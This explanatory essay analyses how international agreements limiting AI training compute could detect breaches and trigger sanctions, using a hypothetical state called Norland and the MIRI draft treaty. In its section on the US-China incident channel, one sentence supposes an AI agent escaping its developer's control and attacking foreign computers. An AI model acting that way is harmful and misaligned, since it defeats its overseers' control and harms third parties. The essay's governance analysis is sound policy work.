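# Sanctions that wait on a later collective decision, and whether compute agreements can rely on them

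## What a triggered sanction is and the steps between a breach and a penalty

A triggered sanction is a penalty that an agreement names or anticipates but that takes effect only after a stated event. Usually, inspectors or a designated body announce that a state has broken the rules, and a council or conference of the parties then votes on whether and how to punish it. The UN Security Council imposes sanctions in this way. Governments that want to limit the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI) may well use triggered sanctions too, since they can then promise consequences without fixing them in advance.

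States have not yet made a compute agreement, which would limit or monitor the computing power used to develop AI. Presidents Trump and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but even that appears in no written statement from their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A drafter therefore has to work from proposals and the record of other treaties.

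### Why an agreement on AI would limit compute

"Compute" means computing power. Developers build an AI model by training it, which means running a very large body of data through it and adjusting billions of its internal numbers along the way. Training uses more compute than any other part of development (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), and training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

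That makes chips convenient to control. They are physical, so an inspector can count them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset and send it across a border in seconds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, and that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A total in FLOP measures the work that went into a training run, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works. A treaty that confuses the two will be hard to apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

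A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement forbids a training run or subjects it to monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and their verification, and finds that four name a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Some proposals add a lower tier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, would require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards.

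Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk but recommend it as a first filter. Algorithms improve each year, so the same amount of compute produces more capability and a fixed threshold goes out of date. For that reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want regulators to have the power to revise the threshold quickly.

Rivals will not accept a limit on trust alone, because a party that stops while another secretly carries on gives up its position for nothing. A compute agreement therefore needs a verification regime, which is the set of declarations, inspections and technical measures that parties use to check one another's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume an opponent who might spend billions of dollars to defeat those checks.

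### The chain from breach to penalty

Verification does not by itself penalize a state that breaks an agreement. The process has six steps: the breach, its detection, a finding that a breach occurred, a collective decision that triggers the sanctions, each state's application of them, and their effect on the violator.

To see how the steps connect, suppose ten states have signed an agreement that forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and requires seven votes to impose sanctions. One of them, Norland, secretly installs 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a converted warehouse. With the chips working at 40% of their rated speed, a training run passes the limit after about eleven weeks.

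Norland's run is a *breach* only if the text makes it one, and that can be unclear because there is more than one way to count training compute. Heim and Koessler would count the main training run alone, while a recital in the European Union's AI Act adds the later refinement of the model. Suppose Norland stops the main run at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and spends another 10²⁴ on refinement. It is then over the limit only if refinement counts. Refinement can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If the counting rule is vague, the process can stop at this step, before anyone has looked for a breach.

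*Detection* comes next. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably identify facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, equivalent to some 10,000 H100s. Norland's warehouse is well under half that size, so finding it would probably require an insider, sales records or a foreign intelligence service. If none of these reveals it, no council will meet to consider the breach.

Suppose a technician leaves the country with photographs. Other governments now have evidence, but they do not yet have a *finding*, an official statement by inspectors or a designated body that a breach has occurred. Norland replies that the chips were only running finished models for customers. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours a halt to advanced AI development, notes that most chips that run AI can also train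 it, so Norland's reply is hard to refute.

The best-known procedure for getting past this point is that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and reports that non-compliance to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

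On paper this is close to automatic, because the wording throughout is "shall". In practice, according to Findlay (2016) in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, the Board may or may not act on a report, and the member states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Safeguards agreements also entitle the accused state to "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board, so governors who doubt the evidence tend to ask for more verification and another report.

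A drafter can shorten this step somewhat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. If Norland then locks inspectors out of the warehouse, they can report the refusal without having to prove what happened inside.

The next step is the *triggering decision*, the later collective decision on which the sanction depends. Article 39 of the United Nations Charter is the classic case. It requires the Security Council to determine that a threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression exists before it decides on measures. The Charter does not define those terms. A commentary in The National (2026) argues that the omission was meant to give the Council flexibility, and that in practice it ties the judgement to the interests of the five states with a veto. Norland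 has no veto, but because sanctions require seven votes out of ten, it can block them if three friends vote against them or abstain.

Months can also pass between one step and the next. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board adopted a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the Board voted to send that resolution and later ones to the Security Council and General Assembly in September 2026, nearly fifteen months later, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions.

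If the vote against Norland succeeds, the next step is *application by each state*. UN members have agreed, under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but each government writes its own export rules and staffs its own customs posts. Suppose the council bans chip sales to Norland. Only a few governments would have to act, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. But with so few suppliers, one reluctant government among them can undo much of the ban.

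The last link is the *effect on the violator*. Norland already owns the 4,000 chips it needs to finish the run, and it can copy the finished model in an afternoon. A ban on sales would hurt its next project but not this one. Sanctions can also take effect without resolving the original problem. In September 2026, a year after UN sanctions on Iran returned, the country had still not admitted inspectors to the nuclear sites struck in June 2025, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

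If each of the five links after the breach held four times out of five, independently of the others, a penalty would take effect in roughly one case in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The links are not independent, since overwhelming evidence makes the finding, the vote and the application all easier. Still, strengthening only one link is unlikely to raise the overall chance of a penalty much.

### Four designs for the decision

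Agreements differ most at the fourth step, which can be designed in four ways. Suppose inspectors have issued a finding on Norland, and five members want to punish it, three are opposed and two abstain.

| Design | What starts the sanction | Result for Norland |
|---|---|---|
| Finding alone | The official statement that a breach has occurred | Sanctions begin; the council's division is irrelevant |
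| Forward vote | Enough members vote for sanctions | No sanctions: five votes fall short of seven |
| Reverse vote | The finding, unless enough members vote to stop sanctions | Sanctions begin: three votes fall short of the seven needed to stop them |
| Responses each party may take alone | Each government's own judgement | Five governments may act at once; the other five need not |

Article XIX of the IAEA statute contains both of the first two designs. A member whose unpaid contributions reach two years' worth automatically loses its vote, although the General Conference may restore it if the member could not help failing to pay. The Conference can also suspend a member that has persistently violated the statute, but only on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds majority. The automatic penalty depends on a sum that an accountant can check, whereas suspension depends on a judgement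 about conduct.

When sanctions start on a finding alone, the politics of punishment move to the earlier stage of making the finding. Findlay recounts that in 2003 the Bush administration pressed the IAEA secretariat to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, because the word was supposed to lead straight to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Tehran and preferred to avoid it. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, took legal advice and wrote "breaches" instead. Inspectors in a compute agreement would face the same pressure over whether to call a warehouse a training site.

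Under a reverse vote, sanctions take effect unless their opponents find a majority to stop them. The leading example is the "snapback" procedure for Iran in Security Council Resolution 2231. It led to the return of six earlier resolutions, as the British ambassador Kitsell (2025) told the IAEA Board.

Responses that each party may take alone don't need a council decision. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival powers. In the model, a government that learns of its rival's secret advance in time restarts its own programme if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. The threat of a restart can deter a breach, but carrying it out ends the restraint that the agreement existed to secure.

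### Why negotiators choose the forward vote

In the case of Norland's warehouse, the forward vote looks like the weakest of the designs that involve a council, but negotiators still have reasons to choose it.

One argument for a forward vote is sovereignty. No government has to punish a partner on an inspector's word, and none faces punishment before a body of states has considered its case. Large powers care a good deal about this. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of advanced AI, VOA reported, and a clause that could automatically trigger sanctions on or by the United States would face that objection.

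Another reason to wait for a collective decision is to protect states from false accusations. Evidence about computing is often ambiguous, and a mistaken finding with automatic consequences could cut an innocent state off from chips that its hospitals and banks also use. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This argument is strong when inspectors must infer a secret training run from power bills and rumours, but much weaker when they have recorded a refused inspection or a missing rack of declared chips, because a vote then adds little to what everyone already knows.

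Agreements probably leave sanctions to a later vote mainly because this lets parties sign now without agreeing on what they would do after a breach. Two governments that could never agree on a schedule of penalties can usually agree on a sentence saying the council will consider appropriate measures. They then have to resolve their disagreement at the worst time, when the accused state is taking part in the discussions and has allies and trade to offer.

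Much of the research on compute agreements has yet to address how parties would decide to respond to a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what triggers a response. Scher and Thiergart place collective decision-making outside the scope of their report.

### The questions a drafter must answer

Assessing a clause that leaves sanctions to a later vote starts with listing the governments that would vote. Norland's partners may be reluctant to punish it because they depend on its trade or protection, and some may have warehouses of their own. The voting rule also matters, including how many votes are needed, whether abstentions count, whether the accused may vote, and what happens if the council reaches no decision. So does the evidence, because a member that would vote for sanctions after inspectors found a locked door may not do so over a pattern of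 electricity use.

Finally, detection, the finding, the vote and the first effective response all have to fit inside the response window, the period after a secret violation begins in which the other side can still respond before it loses its position. In Gan's illustrative model, the time a rival needs to catch up with a paused leader sets this window. The window shrinks from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.74 months after two years, because compute keeps growing while development stands still.

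## What drafted compute agreements say about punishing a breach

A compute agreement most needs the consent of the United States and China. Their presidents discussed AI at summits in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen that November, but the reported results include no limit on compute, no inspections and no penalties. Enforcement clauses are still found only in drafts by researchers, who did not have to get a rival government to agree to them.

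### What Washington and Beijing have settled

The September summit produced a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a phrase in both the American and Chinese statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries were still setting up the channel in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a speech.

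Such a channel could carry a warning that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and is attacking foreign computers. It would do little to police a limit on compute, because it relies on each government to report its own failures, and no government would report its own secret training run. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that even to exchange warnings, both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

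The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little on this point. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, China's official summary promised an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole but did not mention AI chips, although three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on Chinese firms' remote access to advanced American chips. The understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), includes a bar on autonomy for "major military actions", but "major" would have to be defined before a breach could be found.

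Verification would be much harder to obtain than a dialogue, because it means letting a rival's inspectors into valuable facilities. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also cites, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow for now.

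### The MIRI draft against the chain from breach to penalty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a complete agreement with a commentary on each article. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, initially with only those two members, would govern the coalition. A technical body under a Director-General would track chips and review training runs.

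| Step | What the draft provides | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Numerical limits on training runs and on undeclared chips | Revisions to the limits |
| Detection | Declarations, each state's own intelligence, whistleblowers, challenge inspections | The council's consent to each challenge inspection |
| Finding | The council "determines" that a violation occurred | The whole judgement, with no deadline |
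| Triggering decision | The council "can take actions" | Whether to act, and how |
| Application by each state | The council can "call for" sanctions and "recommend" stronger measures | Each government's decision to comply |
| Effect on the violator | Possible surrender of hardware, or action by individual states to disable it | Whether anyone orders or attempts either |

The draft is strongest on the definition of a breach. Article V obliges every state to declare any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Norland's warehouse, with 4,000, is at 250 times that limit, so inspectors who get inside can establish a breach by counting. Norland can no longer excuse itself by saying that the chips were only serving customers. The undeclared cluster is an observable breach, which inspectors can record without inference, whereas the secret training run was an inferred breach, which they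 must conclude from indirect evidence.

The cluster limit also supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas Norland's 4,000, at 40% of their rated speed, would reach it in a little over a week. Refining models that predate the agreement has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, because many of them are already public and nobody can recall them.

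Under the draft, a monitored training run may not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. If the two powers disagree, the run does not happen, which is the cautious result. Penalties also require their agreement, but in that case disagreement benefits the violator, who goes unpunished.

Article XI sets out the complaints procedure. Any party may raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues modeled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, but chose five because computing moves faster than chemistry. If the answer does not satisfy the complainant, it can ask the council to adjudicate, but the council has no deadline and breaks no rule if it never reaches a decision.

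If the council finds a violation, it may "require" additional monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, but it can only "call for" sanctions. Norland would therefore face two stages of political decisions. The council would decide whether to ask for sanctions, and each government would then decide whether to impose them. A clause obliging the parties to carry out the council's decisions, like the one in the UN Charter, would remove the second stage, at least on paper.

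The draft lets an official change compute thresholds before the council votes, but it has no equivalent provision for penalties. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the thresholds at once, and the change lasts thirty days unless the council extends it. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so a hostile member might end the change sooner. During those thirty days, though, the change stands unless someone acts to stop it.

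### The accused party's vote

Article III provides that "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and a proposal without consensus fails. The articles on the council, inspections, disputes and Protective Actions do not bar a member from voting on its own conduct.

Suppose China suspects the United States of running a secret training project. China asks for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, but the council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States can block it. China then obtains evidence from an American whistleblower and asks the council to find a violation. The United States blocks the finding by voting no. Even if it let the finding pass, it could still block every penalty that followed.

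China might argue that judging a past violation is not a "proactive" decision and so does not need consensus. The draft does not define "proactive", but it also provides no other voting rule, and the argument would probably end in a dispute about procedure.

Larger bodies usually exclude the accused from the vote, but this would not work in a council of two. If China accused the other member, China would vote alone and its accusation would decide the case. A reverse vote, in which sanctions begin unless both members agree to stop them, would have the same result, because China would not agree to stop sanctions it had asked for. With one vote on each side, any rule has to favour either the accuser or the accused. A third vote would break the tie, but neither superpower has an obvious reason to let another state cast it.

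The two-power council could punish a third country quickly and forcefully if neither the United States nor China objected. But if that country hosts American bases or supplies China with minerals, one friendly council member is enough to block the penalty. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the council later, and under consensus each new member would have a veto. If each member independently supported a given penalty 90% of the time, two members would both support it 81% of the time, while five would all support it only 59% of the time.

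Appealing to the UN does not solve the problem. The commentary on Article XI suggests that the council's recommendations could go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the council would first have to agree on a recommendation, and the United States and China have vetoes in the Security Council as well.

A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, uses the same training thresholds but has a larger Executive Council, with fifteen members. It accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Five of the council's seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. Each member has one vote, none has a veto, and the default rule is a simple majority. If the United States were accused of a breach and all fifteen members attended, it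 would need seven other governments to withhold their support to block a decision. An ordinary decision takes fewer votes than appointing the agency's Director-General, which needs two thirds.

That solves the problem of the accused party's vote in principle, but it requires Washington and Beijing to let a majority of other states judge their data centres, and either might well prefer no agreement. Scher and colleagues designed their council to match the present distribution of power, and it is probably the easier of the two designs for a great power to sign. However, nobody can use its penalties against the states with the most chips.

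### Acting without the council

The two-power draft lets a state act without a prior vote, so its own veto cannot block the action. Under Article XII, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The state judges for itself whether the evidence is credible. Protective Actions may include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the state should first try milder measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans.

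Article II makes this right easier to invoke because unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed" to have the aim of creating superintelligence, so the acting state does not have to prove the violator's intent. This is the closest the draft comes to an automatic consequence, although a breach permits other states to act without obliging them to. The presumption covers only the training limits. A warehouse full of undeclared chips breaches Article V but does not by itself establish that anyone has begun a forbidden training run.

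The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. If it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate, it can respond with the measures in Article XI. But this too requires consensus, so a council member that ordered the strike could block any rebuke, just as a superpower that cheats could block its own punishment.

Nearly all the deterrence between the United States and China in this draft therefore comes from what each might do alone. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that states will do what they think their security demands whatever a treaty's terms, and that an explicit clause makes the threat clearer and allows the treaty to limit it. Under the draft, a state that acts alone must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or seek regime change.

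The argument is reasonable up to a point, but its precedents are weak. The military and cyber operations cited as precedents are the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would carry a risk of war that few leaders would accept over a disputed training run, and each side knows this about the other. Under the draft, parties should also not treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, but the state under attack would usually be a party itself, and it is hard to believe that it would comply.

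The draft makes each power less likely to act on a false alarm than if it relied on its spies alone. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both powers unfiltered, and each power also runs its own verification effort. But neither would have a neutral finding with which to persuade third countries that it was right to act.

### Leaving the agreement

A state accused of cheating may decide to leave. Article XV allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put the country's supreme interests at risk. During that year, the state must remove all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable, under the coalition's supervision. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

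The text sets a stricter rule for a state that leaves openly than for one that cheats in secret. A departing state "will" give up its hardware, while a cheating state does so only if the council requires it. This difference may matter little in practice. A government that has decided to race for superintelligence is unlikely to dismantle its data centres first, and if it refuses, the other parties again have only Article XII to rely on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then endured the sanctions.

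They also list measures that would make leaving physically harder. The two powers could install switches that let either one permanently disable the other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their approval. Key facilities could be located in third countries, which could confiscate them. The draft leaves out all of these measures in favour of what its commentary calls "minimal deterrence methods". Each omitted measure would give the other parties direct control over the violator's hardware, which a recommendation from the council would not.

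### Why the drafters left penalties open

Scher and colleagues do not say directly why the council "can" punish rather than "must", but the purpose they give for Article XI partly explains it. They intend the article to let the parties consult one another and clear up doubts, and they hope its short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. On this view the council exists more to keep frightened governments from attacking one another too soon than to punish them, so a quick conversation would matter more than a fixed list of penalties.

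They also want both powers to join, with each getting the assurance it needs while giving up as little autonomy as possible. They assume that strong states will sign only what suits their security and economic interests. A small council also makes the agreement quicker to adapt, since fewer governments have to consent to a change.

They mention another advantage of consensus when discussing amendments. A government under pressure from its industry cannot loosen the limits unless the other power agrees. This is a good reason to require consensus for weakening the agreement, but it is not a reason to require it for punishing a breach, and a drafter could write a separate rule for each.

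Another, simpler explanation is that the text is an illustration. Scher and colleagues call many of its numbers guesses, leave much of the detail to annexes, and expect real parties to negotiate the rest. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil left even more for later in their 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap, which called for negotiations to create the agency that would enforce it.

Some of the newest work concentrates on verification. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If they are right, a finding of breach would be easier to reach and harder to dispute, which might be enough to persuade a council with several undecided members. It would help less in a council of two, because the member that most needs persuading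 is the accused, which already knows whether it cheated.

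## Why states entitled to punish often do not

A council can have a clear finding of a violation and still do nothing. To predict whether it will act, a drafter has to work out what each voting government would gain and lose by punishing, and then count the likely votes.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in a *Foreign Affairs* article in January 1961. Governments were then discussing a nuclear test ban, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction to its violation (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

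Suppose inspectors would detect Norland's secret training run with probability p, the council would then impose sanctions with probability r, and Norland would lose L from the sanctions. Norland keeps the finished model either way, and the model is worth G. Norland expects to lose by cheating only if p × r × L is greater than G. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.25, the loss from sanctions must be more than five times the gain from the model. Perfect detection would only reduce that to four times, whereas doubling the chance that the council imposes sanctions would reduce it to two and a half times.

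Iklé also thought the kind of response mattered. The injured state might only restore the position it would have held without the agreement, which for a compute agreement would mean restarting its own paused AI programme. A cheater would then gain if nobody noticed and be no worse off than without the agreement if somebody did. Iklé argued that to deter cheating, the other side must be visibly ready to go further, spending more on defence and risking sharper military competition. His earlier memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), also considered world opinion, but he expected little from it because the public soon forgets.

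Voters and taxpayers would bear these sacrifices, so the response has to survive domestic politics. In the years between the world wars, American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. Domestic politics prevented an effective response, according to Robert Kaufman, whom Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) cite in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

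### Who pays for a punishment

Sanctions hurt the states that impose them, usually through lost trade, while every member benefits when a violator stops, including those that did nothing. Suppose Norland's nine partners would each gain 3 units of security if Norland closed its warehouse. With a chip ban severe enough to force the closure, the partners would lose 12 units in total, however they divided the burden. Their gains would total 27 units, 15 more than their losses.

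| Who bears the cost | Result for those who pay | Result for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | – | 0 |
| One state alone | −9 | +3 each for eight states |
| All nine equally | +1.67 each | – |
| Three chip suppliers equally | −1 each | +3 each for six states |

Each of the nine partners would like somebody to punish Norland, but none gains by punishing it alone, so each waits for another to act. A binding vote can end the waiting. If it spreads the burden evenly, all nine gain and have reason to vote yes.

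A chip ban, however, would cost the countries that make chips more than the others. In the last row of the table, the three suppliers and Norland vote no, leaving only six of the seven votes the agreement requires. The sanctions fail even though the nine partners as a group would have gained 15 units. The other six could get the sanctions passed by paying each supplier a little more than 1 unit, and they would still gain substantially.

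The vote has less effect when the council can only "call for" sanctions, as in the MIRI draft, because members can vote yes without giving anything up and leave others to impose the sanctions.

Members also differ in how much they gain from punishing a violator. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's breaches, and that East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. A secretly trained AI system might threaten distant countries as much as near ones, but a distant government that doubts this will see almost no gain in punishing Norland. A drafter should therefore ask which members believe such a system would threaten them.

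Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, notes that when members cannot exclude a violator from the benefits of cooperation, such as cleaner air, each state's incentive to punish falls as membership grows. In an agreement between only the United States and China, the injured side would not have to wait for other members to act. The problem returns if its response depends on Dutch or Taiwanese companies refusing to sell to the violator.

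### Allies, inspections and doubts about the evidence

Some governments would vote against punishment even if it did not harm their trade. A member may depend on the accused for protection or value it as an ally, as Russia has valued Syria when voting in the Security Council. Favouritism can also be milder. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, suggests that governments find it easier to treat a like-minded government's violation as minor when the agreement does not fix a penalty.

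Members may also expect to need leniency themselves. Downs uses this to explain the weak penalties in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade agreement before the World Trade Organization. Politicians wanted free trade most of the time, but they knew they might want to break the rules in a bad recession and could not specify in advance when. They accepted penalties high enough to discourage frequent violations but low enough to bear when necessary. A government with an undeclared data centre would have a similar reason to go easy on Norland.

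States also fear that sanctions will drive the accused out of the agreement and end the inspections. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Norland responds by expelling the inspectors and keeping its warehouse open, and that each partner values the lost inspections at 2 units. Even with the cost shared equally, a partner's expected result falls from +1.67 to −0.33 (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 − 1.33). Norland therefore has good reason to threaten to leave as the vote approaches. The threat's credibility depends on what Norland would lose by leaving, such as access to chips or to other members' research.

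Iklé expected that an injured state would sometimes let a violation pass because responding could endanger long-term policies it considered more important. Between the United States and China, almost any trade or security negotiation could give the injured state such a reason not to respond.

Ambiguous evidence makes all these motives easier to hide. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons, but it failed to convince many of its allies of these "Yellow Rain" allegations. According to Roberts, many of them concluded that they could not trust American evidence. But he adds that other governments must also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. A useful test is to ask a hesitant government before the vote what further evidence would satisfy it, because one with honest doubts should be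 able to name something.

States can also have sound reasons for caution. Downs warns that if they punish a breach that did not happen, the accused may retaliate and the dispute may escalate. He would prefer to require more evidence before punishing, but make the penalty heavier. He concedes that this is hard for politicians, because their opponents can accuse them of ignoring violations. Domestic politics can therefore push a government to punish too soon, as well as keep it from punishing at all.

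### A promise that may not be worth keeping

States lose little by threatening sanctions before a breach, and the threat may prevent one. If a breach happens anyway, the members must decide whether to accept the losses that come with imposing the sanctions. Koremenos asks whether the punishment would still be in the interest of every state other than the violator at that point. If it would not, those states will be tempted to bargain it away, and a violator that foresees this has little to fear.

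Some penalties are worth applying because the punishers profit from them. Koremenos cites the International Coffee Agreements, whose members managed to write such penalties. Punishing a government for abusing its own citizens, by contrast, can be expensive and brings the punisher no material benefit.

Compute sanctions could leave the states that impose them better or worse off, depending on timing. Suppose Norland finishes its training run before the council votes, and a chip ban that late would bring each partner only 1 unit of benefit instead of 3. Each partner's equal share of the cost is 1.33 units, so all nine would now lose by punishing Norland, though they would have gained by doing so during the run.

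They might still punish Norland to warn other states. But every member benefits from the warning no matter who does the punishing, so the free-riding problem comes back. Punishment is more likely if chips are scarce, because suppliers can sell to other customers what they refuse to sell to Norland. A ban would then cost them little, and the compliant members might even gain from it.

### What an unused penalty means

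Many penalty clauses also go unused without any obvious failure by a council. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two American scholars of international law, hold that states generally comply with their treaties for reasons that have little to do with enforcement. In their view, most breaches come from ambiguous texts, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that governments cannot control. Their remedies are consultation, help with compliance, and openness about what each party is doing. They also doubt that sanctions are fair, because sanctions work best against weak countries and only major powers can impose them alone.

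Some breaches of a compute agreement would fit this account. For example, a company might exceed the compute threshold because the counting rule is vague, and the sensible response would be to clarify the rule. A hidden warehouse with 4,000 chips fits the account much less well.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is high but dispute what follows from it. States choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one they expect everybody to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its record doesn't show that rehearsals are useless.

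A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many arms treaties are shallow. SALT II, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1979, reduced the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them.

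A deeper treaty gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat to enforce it. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries whose tariffs stand at 100%. If they agree to cut them by 5%, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to prevent cheating. No threat, even of permanent suspension, can sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

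The best evidence against Downs and colleagues comes from arms control. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Neither treaty provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues admit there is no easy answer to these cases. They suggest that the treaties seem to require large changes only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. This explanation is less convincing for the missile treaty, which dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

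Downs later tested the argument on fifty environmental agreements to which the United States was a party. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and five referred vaguely to "appropriate action" or something similar. Ten provided for a specific sanction, a sanctioning procedure, fines or domestic enforcement. Downs measured each agreement's depth by how much behaviour had changed, a measure he calls crude, and found a strong correlation (0.74) between depth and strength of enforcement. Because depth was measured this way, the correlation cannot show whether ambitious states wrote stronger penalties or stronger penalties produced more change.

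The selection argument is a serious warning for a compute agreement. Halting training runs that both powers badly want would be very deep cooperation, and good compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that such a halt would hold.

States may also have no record of imposing sanctions because the threat worked. Daniel Drezner, in his work on economic threats, argues that a sanction of any kind may deter without being imposed. Researchers who count only imposed sanctions miss the cases in which the target gave way beforehand and are left with the more stubborn ones. Downs makes a similar argument about dispute procedures. Two states may settle privately because each knows that a formal case would otherwise follow, much as a defendant accepts a plea bargain to avoid a trial.

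To tell an idle clause from a successful one, it helps to look at several things besides the number of penalties:

- *Known breaches.* If members know of serious, deliberate breaches and do nothing, the clause is idle. If such breaches are rare although cheating would pay, it may be working.
- *Timing.* Accused states that back down shortly before a vote probably take the vote seriously.
- *Changes in the clause.* If parties comply better after strengthening a penalty, while similar states outside the agreement do not change, the penalty is a plausible cause.
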